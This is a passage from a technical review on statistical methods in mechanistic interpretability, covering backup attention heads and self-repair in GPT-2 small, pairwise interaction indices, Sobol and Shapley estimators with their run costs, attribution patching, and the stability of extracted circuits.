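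When a set $\mathcal{S}$ of heads is removed, the change in head $u$'s effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions between $u$ and members of $\mathcal{S}$, including interactions among three or more heads. This follows because the effect of a joint ablation can be written as a sum of single effects and interactions. Subtracting the terms that don't involve $u$ leaves $u$'s own effect plus every term that combines $u$ with members of $\mathcal{S}$. Two ablations per candidate therefore give the total interaction without a search over all the combinations, but they don't give the individual interactions.

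The method identified the eight documented backups among 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score computed in the intact network alone reached 0.665, and measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the logits. The average AUROC was 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage that does.

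They then froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs while removing the name movers. This reduced the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads therefore do carry out the repair. Adding them to the circuit without backups also narrowed the gap between its response to losing the name movers and the full network's response, from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads selected only for their effect after the removal narrowed the gap further, to 0.18, but knocking them out was less similar to knocking out the documented backups.

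The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In twelve other tests on GPT-2 small, the scores had a positive rank correlation with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models tested, the selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads, but they outperformed the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. The method also requires the experimenter to know the primary set in advance. Because $\mathcal{E}$ ignores direction, it can miss a head that changes between harmful and helpful. Head 11.2 goes from harmful to helpful, yet its effect measured on the margin alone shrinks from 0.36 to 0.24.

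### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. In each of the four language models they studied, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on whether the model judged a statement true. They shifted these neurons' activations in graded doses from their normal values towards those for the opposite answer. A backup that responds only to failure should contribute a constant amount at first and then increasingly more.

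The contributions changed roughly linearly with dose. Of 81 later directions (neurons and similar units), 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those moved against the core. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. In Qwen2.5-7B, one counterweight's contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7 across the tested doses, which extended past a full reversal of the core's signal. Counterweights already oppose the core in the normal network, so removing the core's signal also removes their opposition. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the name movers can influence followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

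This is good evidence against a threshold, at least for these tasks, but a component can respond linearly and still be a backup. The documented backups in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 to the margin before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and three times as much afterward.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found two kinds of response. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, the backups' contribution rose and the suppression of copied words fell almost to zero. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads increased the suppressing heads' contribution but did not reproduce the backups' response. The suppressing heads fit the counterweight account well, but the backups' response seems to require some other change in the network.

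### One number for each pair

Game theorists have several indices for the interaction between two players. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the components in $T$ are on. The interaction of components $i$ and $j$ in the presence of $T$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is the excess damage with its sign reversed, so backups have negative values. The value can change with $T$, and the indices differ in how they average over $T$.

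- The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single player in a random order and uses the components that come before it.
- The Shapley–Taylor index, when it stops at pairs, places the two components separately and uses the components that come before both.
- The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set $T$ equal weight.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed the second of these in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They wanted the scores of single components and pairs to add up to the total output. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that scores from the other two indices do not. For the output $Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3 + cZ_1Z_2Z_3$, the Shapley interaction index gives each of the three pairs $c/2$, for a total of $1.5c$, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair $c/3$, for a total of $c$.

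Any average can hide interactions, as a majority vote among three components shows. The output is 1 if at least two components are on. When the third component is off, the other two are both needed, and their interaction is +1. When it is on, either of them is enough, and their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, the same value it gives two components that never interact. The Shapley–Taylor index is 1/3 because it gives more weight to cases where fewer other components are on.

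Shapley–Owen effects apply the first kind of averaging to explained variance. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, write the effect of a set $u$ as

$$\mathrm{Sh}_u = \sum_{w \supseteq u} \frac{m(w)}{|w| - |u| + 1},$$

where $m(w)$ is what remains of the closed index of $w$ after subtracting the terms for all its smaller subsets. With independent inputs, $m(w)$ is the Sobol interaction index, so no Shapley–Owen effect can be negative. The two-copy example gets +1/3 under the product distribution, and so does the version in which both components are needed. On ordinary prompts, both versions get −1 because the components are copies. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) describes these effects as a way to learn whether inputs work together or against each other, but with correlated inputs the sign may reflect only the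 correlation.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose replacing the single number with three. They measure a component's gain, which is how much adding it reduces the network's loss, in every context, meaning every set of other components that could already be present. Let $\pi$ be the gain when no other components are present. The unique part is the smallest gain in any context, the redundant part is $\pi$ minus the smallest gain, and the synergistic part is the largest gain minus $\pi$.

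In the two-copy example, the gain from adding a component is 1 if the other is absent and 0 if it is present, so the component's profile is 0 unique, 1 redundant and 0 synergistic. If both components are needed, the gain is 0 if the other is absent and 1 if it is present, so the profile is 0 unique, 0 redundant and 1 synergistic. Neither the Sobol nor the Shapley scores distinguish these two cases.

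A theorem by Aghilar and colleagues concerns three independent fair bits and an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 (a three-way XOR). Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three determines it. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4, depending on the input, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 0. The three-part profile is 0, 0 and 1/2 for each bit, which correctly shows pure synergy. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a signed number for each pair mixes up the three kinds of effect.

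The theorem is narrow, as they acknowledge. It describes one function, and they extend the argument only to cases where all interactions involve at least three inputs. The zero for Shapley–Taylor holds only if the index scores triples as well as pairs. The triple then gets the full +1/2 or −1/2. If the index stops at pairs, the formula of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives each pair a third of that, or 1/6 in magnitude. The majority vote is a clearer example of mixing, since its pairs do have both kinds of interaction.

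Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on ten heads from the John-and-Mary circuit, running all 1,024 combinations. They define a pair's synergy as its largest positive interaction in any context and its redundancy as its largest negative one.

| Pair of roles | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
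| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The last row makes sense because duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name in two different ways. The first two rows agree with Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that S-inhibition heads depend on these earlier heads. But both groups of same-role pairs have more synergy than redundancy, which contradicts a caption that describes such pairs as mostly redundant. None of the ten heads is a documented backup, so this test doesn't show whether the method can find backups.

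Using the smallest and largest values also creates problems. A single unusual context can determine the score, even if ordinary prompts never produce anything like it. Noise also inflates the result. If the true interaction between a pair of heads were zero in all 256 contexts, the largest of the independent noisy estimates would still be about 2.8 standard errors above zero. With more components, an experimenter can test only some of the contexts and may miss the true minimum, so the unique part tends to come out too high.

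The redundant part can also measure harm. Name mover 9.6 had a gain of 0.153 when none of the other nine heads was present and −1.214 in its worst context, so its redundancy is 1.368. Most of that comes from a context in which adding the head makes the answer worse, whereas a true spare would add nothing. The full list of gains by context would distinguish a harmful head from a spare one.

### Three sources of an interaction term

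A network that only adds can produce both a negative interaction index and the excess damage typical of a backup. Suppose that a later component computes $X_2 = -0.7X_1$ and the output is $Y = X_1 + X_2$. The measured interaction depends on the experiment:

| Experiment | Interaction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the two components independently | Sobol index of 0 | The output is a plain sum |
| Observe ordinary prompts | Sobol index of −1 | Each component determines the other |
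| Zero them when $X_1 = 1$, with $X_2$ recomputed | Excess damage of +0.7 | $X_2$ responds to the loss of $X_1$ |

In the last row, the normal output is 0.3. Zeroing $X_1$ makes $X_2$ zero as well, so the output falls by 0.3. Zeroing $X_2$ raises the output by 0.7, and zeroing both lowers it by 0.3. The separate changes add up to a rise of 0.4, so the excess is 0.7.

An interaction term can therefore reflect non-additive computation, statistical dependence between the components, or the network's adaptation to the intervention. Sampling the components' values independently removes the dependence. Freezing the later component removes the adaptation, and in this example the excess damage becomes zero. But freezing can hide non-additive computation in later heads.

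Adding a fixed change to each activation, instead of overwriting it, avoids this problem. Subtracting 1 from $X_1$ lowers the output by 0.3, since $X_2$ still responds, and adding 0.7 to $X_2$ raises it by 0.7. Doing both raises it by 0.4, the sum of the two separate changes. Any remaining excess must come from a non-additive step somewhere in the network, provided that the output measure is additive, like a logit margin, and not a threshold, like accuracy.

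## Which estimator should be used, and how stable are its rankings?

Testing every pair of components for interaction quickly becomes expensive. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which form 12,090 pairs. Patching each pair on 500 prompts would take about six million forward passes (runs of the network on one prompt). Scoring the 156 components singly is much cheaper. With one donor for each of 500 base prompts, Jansen's formula needs one ordinary run and 156 patched runs per prompt:

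$$500 \times (1 + 156) = 78{,}500.$$

The ordinary runs also supply the donor activations if the donors come from the same 500 prompts. Halving a standard error usually takes four times as many runs, so an inaccurate formula needs many more runs to reach the same precision.

### Formulas for total indices

Let $Y_n$ be the output on the $n$-th of $N$ random settings of the inputs, and $Y_n^{(i)}$ the output after redrawing input $i$. Let $\bar Y$ and $\hat V$ be the estimated mean and variance of the output. Jansen's estimator averages squared differences, while an older one by Homma and Saltelli averages products:

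$$\hat T_i^{\text{Jansen}} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_n \left(Y_n - Y_n^{(i)}\right)^2, \qquad \hat T_i^{\text{product}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\hat V}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n Y_n Y_n^{(i)} - \bar Y^2\right).$$

The product formula uses Sobol′'s approach to estimate the closed index of all inputs except $i$, then subtracts it from one. A later version by Saltelli and colleagues takes the products from one set of runs and the mean and variance from another. The Janon–Monod version estimates the mean and variance from the ordinary and redrawn outputs together.

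These details matter most for unimportant components. Suppose the margin has mean 3 and variance 1, and the network ignores component $i$, so redrawing it doesn't change the margin. Jansen's estimator gives exactly 0. Saltelli's version subtracts the squared mean of one sample from the average square of another. With 500 prompts in each sample, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.4. Most of this error comes from the mean of 3, which doesn't affect the margin's variance.

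In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) compared eight estimators. The results of earlier comparisons depended heavily on the researchers' choice of test functions and sample sizes, so Puy and colleagues drew these at random. Each trial used 3 to 100 independent inputs, 10 to 1,000 total model runs, and a test function randomly assembled from ten simple shapes. Jansen's and the Janon–Monod estimators were the two most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for estimating the index values. Razavi and Gupta's estimator came third for ranking and Azzini and Rosati's for values. The other estimators, including Saltelli's, were considerably worse.

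*Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) also recommends Jansen's estimator for total indices. This estimator is never negative, it is zero when the true index is zero, and no comparable estimator has a smaller error in large samples.

Closed indices need a different formula. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares several estimators using the same number of model runs. The usual pick-freeze estimator subtracts a squared mean from an average product, which works badly when the index is small because the two numbers are nearly equal. For indices below about 0.1, an estimator by Owen does better because it multiplies two differences between outputs, which cancels any constant in the output. It needs four runs per sample instead of two.

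A more obvious method, nested simulation, fixes an input at each of several values, averages the output over $n$ draws of the other inputs, and computes the variance of those averages. This overestimates the true index $S$ by $(1 - S)/n$, so with three draws an irrelevant input appears to explain a third of the variance. Even with the best balance between fixed values and draws, halving the error takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times as many for pick-freeze. Zhang and Chen proposed a correction that restores the pick-freeze rate.

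### Shapley effects by random orders

With 156 inputs there are far too many orders to try them all, so estimators sample some at random. In the algorithm of Song and colleagues, each order requires an estimate of the unexplained variance after each step. According to Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, the total cost is

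$$N_v + m(d-1)N_oN_i,$$

where $N_v$ runs estimate the output variance, $m$ is the number of orders, $N_o$ is the number of conditions sampled at each step, and $N_i$ is the number of runs under each condition. The recommended settings are $N_o = 1$ and $N_i = 3$, with the rest of the budget spent on more orders. For 156 components and 500 orders, this takes 232,500 runs plus $N_v$.

Goda's algorithm for independent inputs needs only $(d+1)N$ runs, which is 78,500 for $N = 500$, the same as for total indices. It draws two settings of the inputs, $x$ and $y$, and a random order, then changes $x$ into $y$ one input at a time. If $F$ is the output at $x$, and $F^-$ and $F^+$ are the outputs just before and after input $i$ changes, the input receives

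$$\tfrac{1}{2}(F - F^+)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(F - F^-)^2.$$

For $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, with $x = (1, 2, 1)$ and $y = (0, 1, 3)$, the output is 3 at $x$. Changing $X_2$, then $X_1$, then $X_3$ to their values in $y$ gives 2, 1 and 3. The resulting contributions are 0.5 for $X_2$, 1.5 for $X_1$ and −2 for $X_3$. Such contributions vary widely, but their averages over many draws estimate the Shapley effects multiplied by the output variance, and their spread gives a standard error without further runs. On a test function with ten inputs, Goda's algorithm had about a tenth of the older algorithm's expected squared error for nearly the same number of runs. Less important inputs also had narrower confidence intervals, because Goda's algorithm estimates each difference directly instead of subtracting two separate estimates.

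### Why dependent inputs need conditional draws

The algorithm mixes values from $x$ and $y$, and when the inputs are dependent, these mixtures don't follow the inputs' joint distribution. Goda therefore proposes redrawing the changed inputs at every step, conditional on the unchanged ones. The number of runs stays the same, but consecutive runs no longer share the changed values, which may make the differences between them much noisier.

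Without this change, the algorithm estimates a different quantity. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are the activations on two ordinary prompts, and the experimenter swaps them one component at a time while holding the rest fixed. For a linear output, each component's average share is the covariance between its term and the output, divided by the output variance. This is the variance-plus-covariance share from the generalised Hoeffding decomposition. For $Y = X_1 - 0.5X_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the algorithm would converge to 1.33 and −0.33, whereas the Shapley effects are 0.8 and 0.2. The shares still sum to one, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

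Conditional draws are easy for Gaussian inputs because a formula gives every conditional distribution. For network components, 500 random orders would require fitting up to 77,500 conditional distributions, one for each set of known components. Where the known components exactly determine the others, even a correct conditional draw would only return the original activations.

### Estimates from existing data

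Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fitting these distributions by treating examples with similar values of the known inputs as conditional draws. Monteiro and colleagues give a limit of about ten inputs for such methods, which is a serious constraint here because a single attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position.

Simpler methods can estimate the first-order index of a single numerical input, such as a neuron's activation. One method sorts the outputs by the input's value and measures how strongly neighbouring outputs correlate. *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference* (Klein and Rochet, 2023) shows that combining the correlations at several distances in the sorted order achieves the smallest possible variance in large samples.

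Another method divides the input's range into bins and compares the average output across bins. Because these averages differ by chance, an irrelevant input gets an index of about $(M-1)/N$ on average with $M$ equal bins and $N$ examples. For 20 bins and 500 prompts, this is about 0.04. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) shows that indices of zero need separate treatment because corrections that are negligible for other indices are as large as the sampling error for these indices. Neither method avoids the problem of activations that identify the prompt.

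### Surrogate models

When each run of a simulator takes hours, engineers fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate model, to a few hundred runs and use it to estimate the indices. Iooss and Prieur did this for a simulation of ultrasonic weld inspection with 11 inputs, seven of them correlated. They fitted a Gaussian process, which interpolates between known runs and estimates its own uncertainty, to 500 runs. It predicted 87% of the output variance. They then evaluated it 300,000 times to estimate the Shapley effects. The confidence intervals were about four percentage points wide, but they accounted only for the randomness of the sampling algorithm, not the surrogate's error.

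Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque separate surrogate error from sampling error by drawing many plausible surrogates from the Gaussian process and resampling the data for each. In a three-input example with a surrogate fitted to only ten runs, the surrogate contributed more error than the sampling did.

Intervals that leave out part of the error can support a false ranking. In *ShapleyX*, for example, Bennett (2025) fitted polynomials to 256 runs of a test function with six inputs and known Shapley effects. Three of the six 95% intervals missed the true value. The fifth and sixth inputs both have an effect of 0.033, but their estimates were 0.025 and 0.033 with intervals that did not overlap, which wrongly indicated that one input was more important than the other.

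A patched run of GPT-2 small takes so little compute that a surrogate is rarely worth this extra error. The regressions on random ablations described earlier are additive surrogates, so their scores should be reported with their prediction error on new ablations.

### Screening and grouping

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons on 500 prompts would take more than 18 million runs. The usual solution is to screen all the neurons with a method that takes little compute, then measure only the promising ones accurately.

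Engineers often screen with derivatives. For independent Gaussian inputs, a standard inequality gives

$$T_i \le \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the input's standard deviation. If the average squared derivative is small enough, the total index must be small too, and the engineer can safely drop the input. A large derivative proves nothing, since the bound may be far above the index.

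Attribution patching also uses derivatives. It estimates the effect of replacing activation $a_i(x)$ with the donor's $a_i(x')$ as

$$\left(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\right)^\top \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_i}(x).$$

Scoring every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass to compute the gradients for each pair of prompts. But the gradients are computed only at the base prompt, not over the whole range of activations, so a small estimate does not guarantee a small effect.

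*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of component that attribution patching misses. The first involves attention weights close to 0 or 1, where the gradient is almost zero. Suppose a weight is a logistic function of a score, and patching in the donor's activation lowers the score from 8 to −2. The weight drops by 0.88, but a linear estimate from the gradient at 8 gives a drop of only 0.003. The second involves direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

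The improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. It recalculates the attention weights exactly for patched queries and keys and uses gradients only for the later steps. It also repeats the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, which disrupts the cancellation. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most influential components with fewer runs than the alternatives, and AtP\* did better still. Averaging over many prompts made the repeated backward passes less useful, because a near-cancellation on one prompt usually doesn't recur on others.

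Exact patching of the top candidates removes false positives, but it doesn't recover important components left off the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist and calculate how large an overlooked effect could still be. This test assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can fail for backup components, which gradients also tend to miss. They also cite a suggestion that attribution patching may be less accurate for whole layers, where a swap is a larger and less linear change. With only 156 components, it is feasible to patch every one exactly.

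Grouping components also saves runs. GPT-2 small has 12 heads and one MLP per layer, so an experimenter could score the 12 layers as groups and then the 13 components in each of the top three. With 500 prompts, this takes 26,000 runs instead of 78,500. For independent inputs, a group's total index is at least as large as that of any member, so the experimenter can safely drop low-scoring groups. This guarantee fails if the whole group takes its activations from one donor, because two members that cancel on every prompt will still cancel after the swap. Giving each member its own donor avoids this, but it creates more unusual combinations of activations.

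### Uncertain scores and uncertain ranks

The simplest way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which draws 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, recomputes every score, and repeats this many times. If the changes in the margin were normally distributed, the standard error of a mean squared change over 500 pairs would be about 6% of the score. The interval that Guo and colleagues report for the first MLP, 0.13 to 0.24 around 0.181, implies a standard error of about 15%. The larger error suggests that a minority of prompts contributes much of the score, which fits the large differences they found between relations. Resampling whole relations instead of single prompts would show how far the result might extend to new kinds of fact.

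The intervals can also fail when inputs are correlated. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque estimated total indices for two inputs with a correlation of 0.9. As the sample grew, the share of 90% intervals containing the true value approached 90% and then fell. At a correlation of 0.99, the true values lay outside the bootstrap distribution. They attribute this to a small bias that the intervals do not account for.

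Dividing by the output variance adds another source of error to the indices, but it doesn't affect their ranking, because every component's index has the same denominator. If 99 prompts have margins close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one prompt has a margin of −2, the variance is about 0.40 with that prompt and 0.04 without it. Every component's index therefore depends heavily on that prompt, and a bootstrap sample of 100 leaves it out 37% of the time.

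A ranking can be clear even when the scores are uncertain. Two components may have wide, overlapping intervals because the same difficult prompts raise both scores, even though the first scores higher in 99% of the bootstrap samples. Comparing the two scores within each sample reveals this. A ranking can also be unclear when the scores are precise, if many of them are nearly equal, as with the near-zero heads in Jantsch and colleagues' comparison. Reporting a range of plausible ranks for each component would show both situations.

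### How much do circuits change?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the stability of circuits built from the highest-scoring connections between components. They scored the connections with attribution patching and variants that average gradients over several points. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the John-and-Mary task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and completing a year with a later one.

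To measure the effect of the data, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, extracted a circuit from each, and compared circuits by Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

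Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share 72% of their connections. New datasets changed the circuits less than bootstrapping did, which is odd because new prompts also add sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, while individual connections vary, but this doesn't explain why the connections varied less with new data.

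Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one pair of settings for the year task produced circuits with an index of 0.086, which the circuit sizes imply means 3 shared connections out of 35. A pair for the John-and-Mary task had an index of 0.071, or 1 out of 14. However, all seven John-and-Mary circuits for this model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they explained the model poorly, their instability is little evidence about the stability of circuits that match the model better.

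The study also computed exact patching effects for single connections in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an effect was often about half its mean, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that identifying circuits from such data is precarious. But when the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. Much of the instability may therefore come from the selection step, where many connections have similar scores and a small change moves some of them across the threshold.

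They suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 89% of their connections. The threshold is a reasonable check on sampling error, but a circuit could also fail it if a component has two equivalent copies and different samples select different ones.

### Errors that more samples do not fix

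Using more prompts reduces a score's sampling error but cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque give an example with exact formulas, so it has no sampling error. The output is the sum of three inputs with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The first input has a correlation of 0.75 with each of the other two, and those two have a correlation of 0.15.

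| Input | Shapley effect | Output variance after cutting its standard deviation by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.46 | 1.95 |
| $X_2$ | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| $X_3$ | 0.36 | 1.60 |

The output's original variance is 2.06. $X_1$ has the highest Shapley effect, but reducing its spread lowers the output's variance least, because $X_1$ mostly carries information about the other two inputs. An engineer who used Shapley effects to choose which input's spread to reduce would therefore choose the wrong one, even with unlimited data.

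Some circuits differ because the experiments that found them measure different things. Replacing activations with an average instead of a donor's value changes what the experiment measures, and so does adding more noise to the corrupted prompt. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this for the noise. Differences between two gradient approximations to the same patching effect are errors, and exact patching can show which approximation is closer. An experimenter can compare how much a score changes under a new replacement with the width of its bootstrap interval. If the change is much larger, choosing the right replacement matters more than adding prompts.

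### Choosing an estimator

The run counts below assume GPT-2 small and 500 prompts or samples.

| What the experimenter wants | Estimator | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| The response of 156 components to donor activations | Mean squared change from exact patching | 78,500 runs |
| The same response as a share of variance | Two donors per prompt, others frozen | 156,000 runs |
| The most influential neurons | AtP\* on all neurons, then exact patching of the top 200 on new prompts | 1,500 passes for basic attribution patching, a few thousand more for its corrections, then 100,500 runs |
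| Total indices of $d$ independent prompt variables | Jansen's estimator | $500(d+1)$ runs |
| Small closed indices of such variables | Owen's four-run estimator | 2,000 runs per variable |
| Shapley effects of $d$ independent variables or switches | Goda's algorithm | $500(d+1)$ runs |
| Shapley effects of a few dependent inputs | Random orders with conditional draws | About $1{,}500(d-1)$ runs, plus those for the variance |
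| Interactions among ten chosen components | Joint patching of all 45 pairs | 22,500 runs, plus the single patches |

The second stage of the neuron search should use new prompts because some neurons make the shortlist partly by luck, so their scores on the original prompts will be too high on average. For interactions, a shortlist based on individual components' scores will miss backup components, so the experimenter should repeat the screening with the leading components removed. The table omits Shapley effects for all 156 components on ordinary prompts because they would mostly measure how completely each activation identifies its prompt.
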